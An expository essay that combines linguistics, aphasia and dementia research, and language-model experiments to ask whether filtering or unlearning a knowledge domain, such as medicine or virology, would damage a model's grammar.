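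The evidence from Alzheimer's disease is less settled. Patients have trouble finding words but make few outright grammatical errors. Bates and colleagues argued that patients' grammar becomes simpler in the same way that their vocabulary does. One patient, asked what happened to a goat in a film, avoided the passive and said, "He was just sitting there and the horse bit him." Healthy people over 65 used fewer passives than younger adults, and Alzheimer's patients used fewer still.

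More recent results favor a partial separation. Denève, Mahut Dubos and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level language deficits in behavioural frontotemporal degeneration and related disorders*, gave 23 language tasks to 85 patients and 40 healthy people. In the 30 Alzheimer's patients, effect sizes, which measure how much of the variation the diagnosis accounts for, were 0.11 to 0.39 on vocabulary tasks but only 0.02 to 0.07 on syntax tasks. People with behavioral frontotemporal degeneration, which often causes apathy and disinhibition, had trouble with both. The syntax tasks asked patients to follow commands, match sentences to pictures and make sentences from given words. These tasks might not detect someone who understands passives but avoids them in conversation, so Bates's observation could still be correct.

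### When concepts fade

A developer who removes a domain wants to remove knowledge without damaging grammar. The closest large-scale human example is semantic dementia, a disease that shrinks the temporal lobes and gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words and objects are. Patients also do badly on tests that use pictures instead of words, so the loss extends beyond vocabulary.

Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues (2007), in *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases*, describe 19 patients aged 58 to 88. On average they could name only about 10 of 60 pictures and think of four or five animals. Yet all spoke fluently, with no apparent damage to syntax. They averaged 72.4% on a word comprehension test and 89.2% on a sentence comprehension test. Every patient did better on sentences than on words, and seven had perfect sentence scores.

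The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap between the averages is not very informative by itself. Fluent speech is also one of the usual criteria for diagnosing semantic dementia, and an influential early description included relatively spared syntax. We therefore can't use a series of diagnosed patients to estimate how often grammar survives when conceptual knowledge deteriorates. These patients do show that grammar can survive a great deal of conceptual loss, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which syntax constantly depends on detailed knowledge of the world.

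Still, the patients had some difficulty with sentences. The woman with the lowest sentence comprehension score, 34.2%, kept asking what words such as "pushes" and "pulls" meant. She had understood only 10% of the items on the word test. The group repeated single words with 99.7% accuracy but averaged only 69% on sentences. Perhaps people remember a sentence partly by understanding it, and a patient who can't understand it has to remember a string of sounds. If so, repeating sentences would depend on meaning, even though it looks like a purely linguistic task.

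Fifteen of the 19 patients had surface dysgraphia, which means that they could spell regular words and invented ones but misspelled irregular words by following the general rules. English-speaking patients make similar mistakes in reading, and may choose *yot* over *yacht* as the real word. Researchers including Karalyn Patterson found that people who lose word meanings often have trouble with irregular past tenses too. Usage-based theory can explain why irregular forms suffer, since many words support each regular pattern while an exception depends mostly on the memory of that one word.

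Pinker's words-and-rules theory predicts the same errors, since damage to the lexicon would spare the rule. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* gives a reason to prefer a more general explanation. Patients with semantic dementia remember that bears are brown, like many animals, but forget that flamingos are pink. They may draw a camel from memory with eyes but no hump. Typical features survive here too while distinctive ones disappear, yet no grammatical rule could preserve the memory of a bear's color. A single kind of memory that learns regularities would account for both the camel drawings and the spelling.

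The connection between meaning and irregular verbs is not perfect, however. According to *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, some patients with damaged word meanings have no special problem with irregular verbs, and others have trouble with irregular verbs but not with meaning. A study of two people with semantic dementia found that their language problems appeared later than their semantic ones, as the damage spread. The paper suggests that meanings and irregular forms may be located near each other in the brain because both are arbitrary and have to be learned one by one. If so, patients would often lose both without the loss of meaning causing the loss of irregular forms.

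Other patients have the opposite difficulty and do worse on regular pasts than on irregular ones. *Problems with tense marking in children with specific language impairment* explains that Pinker and Ullman took these two groups as a double dissociation between rules and lexicon, while critics pointed to problems with the sounds of regular forms. Brain scans give Pinker and Ullman some support. In *Fronto-temporal brain systems supporting spoken language comprehension*, responses to regular and irregular pasts were related to activity in different brain areas. But a regular past such as *jumped* can be split into a verb and an ending, while an irregular past cannot, so we would expect a difference in processing even if speakers store both in the same way.

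People usually develop semantic dementia after decades of speaking, and the average age of onset in the Brazilian series was 66.6. By then, patients had used their sentence patterns with a very wide range of words. Their situation resembles unlearning, so we can learn little from it about filtering.

### Losing one category

Semantic dementia affects knowledge in general, but some people lose mainly one category of knowledge, which is closer to what developers want to do to a model. In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four people who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) recount in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* that these patients had great difficulty with living things such as spiders and ducks, but did better with objects such as umbrellas and wheelbarrows. Warrington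 and Rosaleen McCarthy reported two stroke patients with the reverse pattern.

Panis, Torfs and colleagues (2017) review the three main explanations for these cases in *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*. Warrington and Shallice thought the brain stored sensory information separately from information about use. People tell animals apart by color, shape and texture, and tools by what they do, so damage to either store would look like the loss of a category. Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton proposed that evolution had produced specialized mechanisms for living and nonliving things. The third explanation is that there is only one system, in which some concepts share more features than others, and damage affects similar concepts together.

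The details of patients' losses fit Caramazza and Shelton's categories poorly. Patients who have lost knowledge of animals have usually lost knowledge of food as well, but they tend to keep knowledge of body parts, even though these belong to living things. Patients who have lost knowledge of manufactured objects tend to have lost knowledge of body parts too. One possible reason is that people learn about both hands and hammers largely through movement and touch. Which knowledge is lost together may therefore depend on how patients learned it rather than on its subject.

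People who have had herpes encephalitis generally have some trouble with all categories of knowledge, and more trouble with living things. GA, a former professional musician who had the disease, has the most difficulty with natural objects but is also somewhat impaired at naming vehicles, furniture and tools. This wider impairment is like the collateral damage from removing a domain. Still, these cases show that knowledge of one area can suffer far more than the rest, which is evidence against the idea that knowledge is so tightly connected that it all fails together. They leave open whether grammar survives the loss, because the usual tests involve naming pictures or matching them to words.

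In simulations, a network without separate modules for living things and objects can have more trouble with either category when damaged, so the opposite cases don't imply that the brain has such modules. A connectionist network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections, and researchers can damage it by cutting connections, removing units or adding random noise. Guest and colleagues worked with a network that stores all its concepts in a shared central hub. In one replication of earlier work, cutting connections harmed naming in general, while adding noise to the weights harmed performance on animals more than on artifacts. When they trained the same kind of network on a different set of items and cut connections, it had more trouble with artifacts.

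So a single system can produce opposite dissociations. Guest and colleagues traced the differences to how consistently features occurred together in each category of training items and how many features its members had on average. A researcher who saw only the test scores might have inferred two modules that did not exist. The network stored concepts and had no grammar, so lesioning it cannot show whether grammar is separate. But Bates and Goodman cite simulations by David Plaut for the same general point, and researchers can now make comparable lesions in language models.

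It is also unsafe to infer a single store from patients who lose words and grammar together, because a stroke can damage two separate systems that are close together or share a blood supply. Dissociations still show that one ability can survive serious damage to another, which is most of what a developer needs to know, whether or not the abilities depend on separate systems.

### The brain's language network

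Researchers can use brain imaging to look for areas that handle both grammar and word knowledge in people without brain damage. When people read or listen, a network of frontal and temporal areas, mostly on the left, responds both to word meanings and to how words combine. It responds most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to invented words.

Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, scanned 47 people as they read twelve-word sentences. Swapping neighboring words as many as seven times did not reduce the language network's response. When the researchers moved related words far apart, the response fell to the level seen for a list of words. They concluded that the network mainly combines words into larger meanings, and can do this even when the word order breaks the rules of English.

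Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, suspected that readers had been mentally repairing the scrambled sentences. They asked people to rearrange words that appeared one by one, and found that people could often restore sentences with local swaps but struggled with sentences presented backwards. A backward sentence keeps related words near each other, so the network should respond strongly to it if word meanings were enough, but the response was relatively low. Syntax evidently matters more than Mollica and colleagues had thought, which supports the generative linguists' view. On both accounts, though, the same areas process words and sentence structure, as usage-based linguists would expect. Brain scans cannot show whether individual cells within those areas specialize.

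The boundary between language and general thinking is clearer. Both teams also located a second network, which is more active during demanding tasks of many kinds, such as remembering eight positions in a grid instead of four. The language network is more selective, which is part of the reason Mahowald and colleagues separate formal from functional competence. Kauf and colleagues found further support for the separation by replacing the content words of sensible sentences with others of the same grammatical type. The language network responded to the resulting grammatical but nonsensical sentences about as strongly as to the originals, so it does not seem to be the part of the brain that checks sentences against knowledge of the world.

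The network does respond less to Jabberwocky sentences, whose content words are invented. Nonsense made from real words produces a full response, so the weaker response to Jabberwocky probably comes from the lack of familiar words, not of plausible meaning. Known words carry clues to sentence structure, such as which nouns can go with a verb. Someone who had forgotten the facts of virology but kept its vocabulary could probably still follow the syntax of a virology paper. Losing the vocabulary too would leave them with fewer clues, and parts of the paper would read like Jabberwocky.

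## What does the usage-based view predict about removing a domain?

Usage-based linguists set out to explain how people acquire a language, so any prediction about deleting a subject from a language model has to come from combining their claims. Together the claims suggest that deletion should be costly:

1. Grammar consists of generalizations from particular uses.
2. Knowing what a word means includes knowing something about its subject.
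3. The texts of any domain therefore teach grammar and shared vocabulary as well as the domain's own facts.
4. Removing those texts therefore costs the model some of its command of language.

The first three steps hold up fairly well for language models. The fourth is the weakest because common patterns occur in texts from every domain.

### Testing the premises

The claim that grammar comes from particular uses is better supported for models than for people. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, call models usage-based in the sense that they learn the structures of language from vast amounts of text. People also connect phrases with what they see, hear and feel, which is why *Dancing with Deer* (2025) expects a model to pair the same forms with very different meanings than people do. Relying on text alone makes models more vulnerable to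 losing a domain. Someone who never reads a medical text can still learn what a fever is by having one, but a text-only model can learn it only from other texts. A formal grammar of the kind McCoy suggests might protect a model during unlearning, but a filtered model would still have to learn that grammar from the remaining text.

Some cognitive linguists state the second premise very strongly. According to Petruck, in *Frame semantics*, understanding any one concept in a frame requires understanding the entire frame. *Lexicography and Ethnographic Semantics* gives the example of Freud's *id*, *ego* and *superego*, which it would make no sense to define separately. Even on that view, a model that lost psychoanalysis would lose those three words together but could still understand buying and selling. Damage would spread further only if most frames depended on one another. The argument requires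 only the weaker claim that using a subject's words properly takes some knowledge of the subject, which is compatible with Putnam's inability to tell elms from beeches.

The third premise is easy to confirm by looking at a domain's texts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a filter that removes individual medical tokens, and they wanted it to catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". That phrase is also an example of how to use *insert* and of a verb followed by its object. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) draw a similar distinction between the tokens of a text that a model is meant to forget. Names, dates and quantities tend to be "forget-specific", while function words, punctuation and syntactic patterns are "structural".

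Yüce and colleagues point out that a model would often produce the structural tokens even if it had never seen the forget texts. A medical article contains many uses of *the*, but so does any other article of the same length. So the fourth step needs the extra premise that the remaining text does not supply enough of the same evidence. This premise is false for common patterns but may be true for patterns that occur mostly in one domain.

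### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that medicine makes up 4% of a model's training text and developers filter all of it out. If the passive occurs 1,000,000 times before filtering, spread evenly over all subjects, 960,000 uses remain. The clinical pattern "present with" plus a symptom, as in "She presented with a fever", might occur 5,000 times. If 90% of those uses are in medical texts, only 500 remain.

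Suppose also that a model's error on a pattern falls as the square root of the number of uses. Then:

error after ÷ error before = √(uses before ÷ uses after)

The error on the passive rises by about 2%, and the error on the clinical pattern roughly triples.

The square root comes from sampling theory. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use it in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* to describe the noise in estimates of how often two tokens occur together. This noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of text. A model's average loss falls more slowly. The part of the loss that more data can remove fell roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of text raised to the power 0.185 for a collection of simple stories, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The table applies all three exponents to the example.

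| Pattern | Uses before | Uses after | Error ratio, square root | Error ratio, exponent 0.185 | Error ratio, exponent 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | 1.02 | 1.008 | 1.006 |
| "Present with" plus symptom | 5,000 | 500 | 3.16 | 1.53 | 1.38 |

The smaller exponents probably underestimate how fast a model learns a short phrase. Cagnetta and colleagues found that extra text helped mainly by letting models use words further back, while predictions from a few preceding tokens improved faster than the average. In any case, the percentage increase in error is more than 60 times as large for the clinical pattern as for the passive.

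Developers can also make up for the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of pretraining documents with their strong filter, then trained for slightly more than one pass through the rest so that the filtered model saw as many tokens as the unfiltered one. If the developers in the example replaced the medical 4% with new general text, the passive would return to about 1,000,000 uses, but the clinical pattern would gain only about 20 uses.

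The calculation treats each pattern as if a model learned it only from its own examples, but related text helps too. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much. They let models read all of their training text but left a chosen skill's tokens out of the loss, so that the models never practiced predicting them. In chess, the skill was responding to check. Marosi and Antal call the contribution of everything else the *corpus support*, τ, measured in units of what the skill's own examples add. If a model keeps a fraction f of the examples, its odds of a correct answer are those of a fully trained model multiplied by:

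(f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ)

The clinical pattern keeps a tenth of its examples, so f is 0.1. With no corpus support, the odds would fall to 10% of their former value. With the support of about 0.15 that Marosi and Antal measured in weaker chess models, they would fall to 22%, and with the support of about 0.015 in stronger models, to 11%. In every skill they tested, including subject–verb agreement in web text, support declined as models improved. Withholding examples of a skill can therefore leave a stronger model further behind an equally strong model that had all the examples. The formula worked well for chess without adjustment but needed fitted parameters for agreement and several other skills, so the 22% is not a forecast for English.

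### Three rival predictions

The usage-based argument is much weaker than the claim that all knowledge is connected and that removing any of it damages the whole, though the two are easily confused. Theories that give grammar its own module predict the opposite, that removing a domain would leave grammar intact. The three views predict different results for tests that developers could run.

| Prediction | Grammar test | Domain vocabulary | Adjacent text |
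|---|---|---|---|
| Wide damage (strong holism) | Scores fall in most areas of grammar | Severe loss | Clear loss, which continues into unrelated text |
| Graded damage (usage-based view) | Common patterns barely change; patterns that relied on the domain get worse | Large loss, worst for words that are rare elsewhere | Some loss, depending on how many words and patterns the two domains share |
| No damage to grammar (separate modules) | No change | Loss of words and their meanings | Loss from missing words and facts, with syntax intact |

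Widespread damage to language looks like the least likely outcome, since people who develop semantic dementia late in life still speak fluently. The usage-based view gives no reason to expect it either. If speakers learn patterns from examples, removing a domain should weaken each pattern in proportion to the examples it loses, and most English patterns would lose very few.

Graded damage and separate modules are harder to tell apart, because both predict almost no change on a test like BLiMP. Its patterns and most of its words are common. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) shows what such a test can miss by rebuilding all 67 of BLiMP's sets of sentence pairs with common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words occur between about once in 6 million words and once in 60 million. One pair contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using *lolled*,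 which is ungrammatical because *loll* takes no object.

Rare words made the sentences much less probable, but in seven base models they lowered the grammar score by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The median change was a gain of 0.4 points for patterns of word form, such as agreement, and a drop of 2.7 points for syntax. Scores fell most where the right answer depended on the particular word, such as whether a verb can be passive or which gender a noun implies. This evidence is indirect, because White and Arase's models had not lost a domain, but it suggests that a filtered model could be much worse at using medical verbs and still get nearly the same overall score, even on a test full of medical verbs.

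A loss of that kind would not be conclusive, because Pinker could say that facts about particular verbs belong to the lexicon. A more informative test would be to rank many patterns by the share of their uses that came from the removed domain, then see whether the damage increases with that share. The usage-based view predicts a steady increase. If grammar is a separate module, a rule the model has learned should work equally well whether the remaining text has a thousand examples of it or a million.

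### Where graded loss should appear

Words with senses in several domains are an obvious place to look for damage. Rathi and Radford note that whether *virus* is relevant to virology or to computer security depends entirely on context. A filter that removes medical text leaves the computing uses, so the model should still know the word but too often interpret it as software. Similarly, it could understand the *culture* of a country but misread "The culture died overnight". These mistakes would be hard to detect from average loss, since the words remain common. A cruder filter could also remove harmless senses. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter dropped documents based on listed terms, such as "pathogen", without using a classifier to check whether the document was about dangerous biology.

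Removing the domain should harm a model's grasp of metaphors drawn from it in a different way. People write about videos that go viral and politicians who are immune to criticism in texts unrelated to medicine, so a filtered model would still learn these phrases. It might have more trouble with a new metaphor, such as a rumor with "a long incubation period and a few superspreaders". Bonial and colleagues studied coercion, a similar process in which a reader adjusts the meaning of a word to fit its context. To understand "I drank the bottle", for example, the reader has to know that bottles hold liquid. Larger models could do this even with invented words. If a metaphor also requires knowledge of its source, a model without epidemiology would have less of the knowledge it needs to interpret the rumor example.

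Rare patterns are vulnerable because few texts outside the removed domain contain them, and a model may lose their meaning before their form. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which fairly small models learned the formal properties of rare constructions, such as *let alone*, but often did not seem to learn their meaning. A filtered model might likewise accept "She presented with a fever" as good English but fail to infer that the fever is why she saw a doctor, and minimal pairs would not reveal this failure.

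A filtered model would probably be unsure about clinical phrases rather than conclude from their absence that they are bad English. People do conclude that an expression is wrong when they repeatedly fail to hear it where they would expect it, which is why English speakers avoid "the asleep cat". But Bonial and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested did not do this with invented words.

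### Missing data and damage by procedure

The argument so far concerns examples that a model never sees, so it applies directly to filtering. With unlearning, any damage could come from losing what the model learned from the domain's texts or from the unlearning procedure itself.

Gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make every token of a forget text less probable, including ordinary words. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", about a murdered French teacher. Only the name and *killed* have much to do with the fact developers want to remove, but the procedure can also disrupt the model's use of *when*, *did* and *get*. In the worst cases, the model produces nonsense unrelated to the prompt. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*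 (2025) likewise warns that penalizing a whole answer can remove general information that also appears in the retained texts.

Yüce and colleagues try to target the forget-specific tokens by measuring each token's *retain conflict*, the lowest combined loss from suppressing the token and preserving performance on the retain data. The conflict should be low for a victim's name and high for *when*. Their proof that the method can find the right tokens assumes a clear gap between the conflict scores of forget-specific tokens and those of other tokens. Words such as *strain* and *culture* may well fall in that gap because they belong to both the dangerous subject and ordinary English.

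*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports this sort of damage in a small Llama model made to forget the 1986 *Challenger* shuttle disaster. One method, GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget questions with normal training on retained ones. After GradDiff, the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on harmless questions that shared words with the topic, such as how deep the ocean's Challenger Deep is. It fell from 36% to 6% on harmless questions that shared the forget questions' sentence structure. Peleg and colleagues then repeated the unlearning with both kinds of harmless question added to the training data. The model still forgot nearly all the target facts, but its average accuracy on retained questions was 45.2%, compared with 23.8% after the first unlearning and 51.1% for the original model. Much of the damage therefore came from how the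 facts were removed rather than from their loss.

The unlearning procedure may also damage some patterns more than others, but possibly in the reverse order. Missing data should do most harm to patterns that occur mainly in the removed domain. Careless unlearning can also harm words and patterns that the domain shares with other text, because the forget texts contain them too. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument about features, the recurring patterns of activity inside a model. If forget and retain texts activate the same features, suppressing those features is more likely to damage retained knowledge. Agreement errors in an unlearned model are therefore poor evidence that it needed virology papers to learn agreement. A filtered model that never saw the papers is a much better test.

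The speed of recovery can also help to distinguish the two. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never practiced responding to check with models that had learned to and then unlearned it by gradient ascent. They then trained both further without any practice at responding to check. Within 12 steps, the unlearned models put 81–91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes rather than on moves that left the king in danger. For the models that had never practiced, that share changed by less than three percentage points. Evidently, unlearning had only suppressed the skill, and most of it remained. This test is harder to interpret for common grammar, because any ordinary text used for the extra training would also teach agreement. Even so, a model that recovered agreement within a dozen steps could hardly have relearned it from scratch.

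## Can a model learn grammar when its direct examples are withheld?

Filtering removes some uses of a pattern, but a model may still learn the pattern from other sentences. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct evidence for a pattern, which is a sentence that contains it, from indirect evidence, which is anything else in the text from which a learner could infer that the pattern is acceptable. To measure how much a model can learn from indirect evidence, researchers delete every sentence that contains a pattern, train a model from scratch on the remaining text, and test it on the missing pattern.

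### A beautiful five days

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", which puts *a* before a plural noun and the adjective before the number. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied how a model could learn this unusual pattern. Their training text had 100 million words, a realistic amount for a person to encounter, and contained the pattern only 2,448 times. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase higher than all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would pass 6.25% of items.

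Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, compared with 47% for models trained without any of the 2,448 examples. The rest of the text therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the improvement over guessing. Even the models trained without the examples gave lower ratings, as people do, to phrases such as "a blue five pencils", which follow the pattern but use the wrong kind of adjective.

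To find the source of this knowledge, Misra and Mahowald also deleted related patterns from the training text, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", which treat several things as a single quantity. This made "a beautiful five days" and similar phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting a larger amount of random text did less harm. Deleting some other patterns that seem related, such as "the usual forty dollars fine", had little effect.

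Another experiment replaced the 2,448 examples with a word order that English never uses, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored only 37% on the invented order, while other models scored higher on the real pattern without ever seeing it. Support from the rest of the language evidently helps more than a couple of thousand direct examples. The variety of examples also mattered, as Bybee's account of type frequency predicts. Models that saw a varied half of the real examples mostly gave new ones higher probabilities than models that saw a repetitive half.

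### Removing one pattern at a time

In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 15 patterns from BLiMP. They made 15 copies of a Wikipedia corpus, each missing the sentences that contained one of the patterns, and trained 160 small models on the copies and the original. Half were transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and half were LSTMs, an older kind.

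One filter deleted every sentence with a prepositional phrase inside its subject, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The models could still read phrases like "a sketch of lights" after a verb, and could learn from simpler sentences that verbs agree with their subjects. They had to combine these two kinds of evidence to prefer *doesn't* to *don't* in the test.

For most patterns, accuracy fell only slightly. The exceptions included subjects with prepositional phrases, quantifiers after *there* ("There aren't many lights darkening"), and *ever* after *only* ("Only Bill would ever complain"). *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes the study, reports that the transformers averaged 68.8% and the LSTMs 66.7% on the patterns they had never seen. The averages over all of BLiMP were 71.9% and 70.4%, but these cover more tests, so the comparison is rough.

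Accuracy does not reflect all of the damage. Filtering generally narrowed the gap in probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but accuracy on a pattern stayed the same if the gap had been wide to begin with. Unchanged accuracy on minimal pairs is therefore compatible with the graded weakening that the usage-based view predicts.

A few of the filters came closer to removing a subject area, because they removed particular words from a grammatical pattern but left the pattern itself in the training data. For the passive, Patil and colleagues deleted only sentences that used the test's verbs in the passive. A model had to accept "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina" after reading passives of other verbs and other uses of *insult*. Patil and colleagues did not list the passive among their exceptions.

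### Which sentences make up the difference

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that had taught models these patterns indirectly. They started with models trained on the full Wikipedia corpus and used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training sentence counted for slightly more or less. For each of the same 15 patterns, they set the direct examples aside, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the other sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained again.

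Deleting the sentences that mattered most to one grammatical pattern reduced accuracy on that pattern by a median of about 12 percentage points more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Accuracy on another pattern typically fell by only 0.3 points.

The influential sentences resembled the pattern in structure more than in vocabulary. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" helped models prefer "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches", presumably because *those* matches its noun. Dai and colleagues also deleted the 60,000 sentences closest in vocabulary to the test items, and this did less harm. A subject filter also selects text largely by vocabulary, so it should do relatively little damage to the indirect evidence for grammar.

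Some patterns nevertheless depend on a small part of the corpus. The models scored 82% on *ever* after *only*, but deleting the sentences influential for this pattern lowered that score by 42 points more than deleting random ones did. Results for this pattern were also among those that got worse in the earlier study. Models do not always generalize from indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues cite several failures, and report that Oba and colleagues found only weak generalization.

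### What the rest of the corpus is worth

Deleting every example of a grammatical pattern is more drastic than removing a subject, which usually leaves most of those examples in place. Marosi and Antal studied intermediate cases by training models of up to 7 billion parameters on only a fraction *f* of the tokens that required a chosen skill. They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else, so any difference in the skill came from the missing training.

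The odds of a correct answer are its probability divided by the probability of a wrong one. Taking natural logarithms turns their formula, with corpus support τ, into a change in the log odds of:

ln((f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ))

This is negative whenever *f* is below 1. The formula comes from treating a model's prediction as a weighted count of what followed similar positions in training. In chess, a player in check has to escape it. Practice at replying to check, with weight *f*, therefore supports only legal moves, while practice at other positions, with weight τ, supports both legal moves and moves that leave the king in danger. More practice at check adds to the legal side alone, so the odds rise in a straight line with *f*:

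odds(f) = odds(0) + f × (odds(1) − odds(0))

Researchers can then calculate τ from one model with all the practice and one with none, because τ ÷ (1 + τ) equals odds(0) ÷ odds(1).

Suppose a model would give the right answer a probability of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) with all the practice, but keeps only a tenth of it. With support of 0.15, the log odds fall by 1.53, the odds become 1.96 to 1, and the probability is 0.66. With support of 0.015, the log odds fall by 2.18 and the probability is about 0.50. The table gives the results for other fractions.

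| Share of practice kept | Probability with support of 0.15 | Probability with support of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 96% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.54 | 0.12 |

These figures are for a single test position. An average over many positions falls less, because very easy and very hard positions barely change. In chess, the log odds of the average fell by 0.55 to 0.67 times the amount the formula gives. With a factor of 0.6, an average of 0.90 would drop to 0.78 or 0.71 if a tenth of the practice remained.

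The formula predicted small chess models with a typical error of 0.04 in log odds. For the capitals of countries in 7-billion-parameter models, the error was 0.14, less than half the difference between two runs that began from different random weights. For subject–verb agreement, which Marosi and Antal measured by choices such as *is* or *are*, the error was 0.26, equivalent to about 5 percentage points on a score of 75%. It fell to 0.10 once they fitted the formula's parameters to the agreement data. The formula was less accurate for agreement possibly because English is less strict than chess, since writers make agreement errors and nouns like *team* can take either verb. The general shape of the curve seems right for grammar, but the exact numbers for any one pattern still have to be measured.

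Better models learn more from indirect evidence, even though support declines as models improve. In chess, support fell from about 0.15 to 0.015, while the odds of a legal reply grew 1.5-fold in models that had never practiced replying to check. Support fell because direct practice helped better models much more, and the odds grew fivefold in models that had practiced these replies.

### When nothing teaches the pattern

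Marosi and Antal's 300-million-parameter models scored 0.50 to 0.51 on subject-verb agreement, no better than chance. The models got no training in choosing between singular and plural forms wherever the tested verbs occurred, so they had little to generalize from. Patil and colleagues' models handled agreement fairly well in most of the sentence types they had never seen, but they had plenty of training on agreement in other sentences. Removing a knowledge domain is much more like Patil and colleagues' experiment, because sentences about every other domain still have verbs that agree with their subjects.

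Another chess experiment more closely resembles subject filtering. Marosi and Antal trained models only on the 9.1% of games without a check, then tested them on positions with a check. The models gave legal moves only 45–52% of the probability, compared with 85–91% in fully trained models. But among legal replies, the models' first choice matched the player's move in 65–68% of games, close to the 68–71% for full training. The models had learned how to choose a good reply from other games, and mainly lacked the rule that the missing games would have taught them.

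As with "a beautiful five days", much of the support for replying to check came from closely related examples, such as practice at avoiding moves that would expose the king. Withholding that practice as well reduced the support by 63%, while withholding practice at random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the number of positions removed.

Models that had already learned agreement were hard to bring down to chance. Their scores were still 0.65 to 0.74 after continued training without agreement practice, and above 0.87 after gradient ascent against the correct verb. A version that pushed models directly toward the wrong form lowered scores only to 0.61–0.70. Early learning evidently persists, much as syntax does in people who develop semantic dementia after decades of speech. Good grammar after unlearning is therefore not evidence that a model trained on filtered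 data would have learned the same grammar.

Models also relearned withheld domains from little text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with 3% of the usual documents on Rust, a programming language, closed half of its accuracy gap with 2.1% of the text needed when training from scratch. Of 12 smaller models trained without Rust, astronomy or Chinese, 11 closed half of their gap with 1.9–7.5% of the domain text.

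### Learning what not to say

Grammar includes restrictions as well as patterns. English speakers say "She gave the library the books" but not "She donated the library the books", although the verbs have similar meanings. Usage-based linguists explain this by *statistical preemption*, in which people learn to avoid a form because they keep hearing another, such as "donated the books to the library", where the first would have served equally well. They explain why people don't say "the asleep cat" in the same way. A rival explanation is that people resist new uses of any verb they have heard often, whichever pattern they heard it in.

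*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared the two explanations in 14 models by measuring how much a verb's less common form raised the model's loss per word. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the increase was 2.41 bits for strongly restricted verbs such as *donate* and 0.33 bits for verbs such as *give*. Each extra bit halves the probability. The increases correlated closely with human judgments (0.79). They also depended much more on how often the verb appeared in the competing form than on how common it was overall, which favors preemption.

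Guo and colleagues then gave a small GPT-2 model extra training on ten verbs. Tripling the usual form widened the difference by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual form narrowed it by 0.29 bits. They argue that preemption explains why the first effect was larger, but acknowledge that it may just be easier to strengthen a preference the model already had.

By contrast, Bonial and colleagues found no preemption for invented words. Unlike people, models did not avoid phrases like "the asneld cat". The models were better at extending a pattern than at restricting one. In one test, the context established that a *glempkit* was a container, and the last sentence was "Then he sipped the glempkit." In 94% of pairs, people preferred this kind of sentence to one that treated a substance as a container. Qwen3-32B, an open model, did so in 85% and GPT-5.4 in 75%, while three models with 7 to 8 billion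 parameters ranged from 49% to 65%.

The two studies are compatible if models learn restrictions mostly word by word. *Donate* is common enough for a model to learn how people use it, but *asneld* has no history of use. A filtered model could have the same problem with technical verbs. Nurses administer a sedative *to* a patient, but a model that had rarely seen *administer* in medical text might treat it like *give* and accept "The nurse administered the patient a sedative." White and Arase's results with rare words fit this explanation, since scores fell most where the right answer depended on a particular word.

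### When only a subject is missing

In the earlier example of a filter for medicine, the model keeps 96% of its practice with passives. By Marosi and Antal's formula, a probability of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.896, even if the developers added no replacement text.

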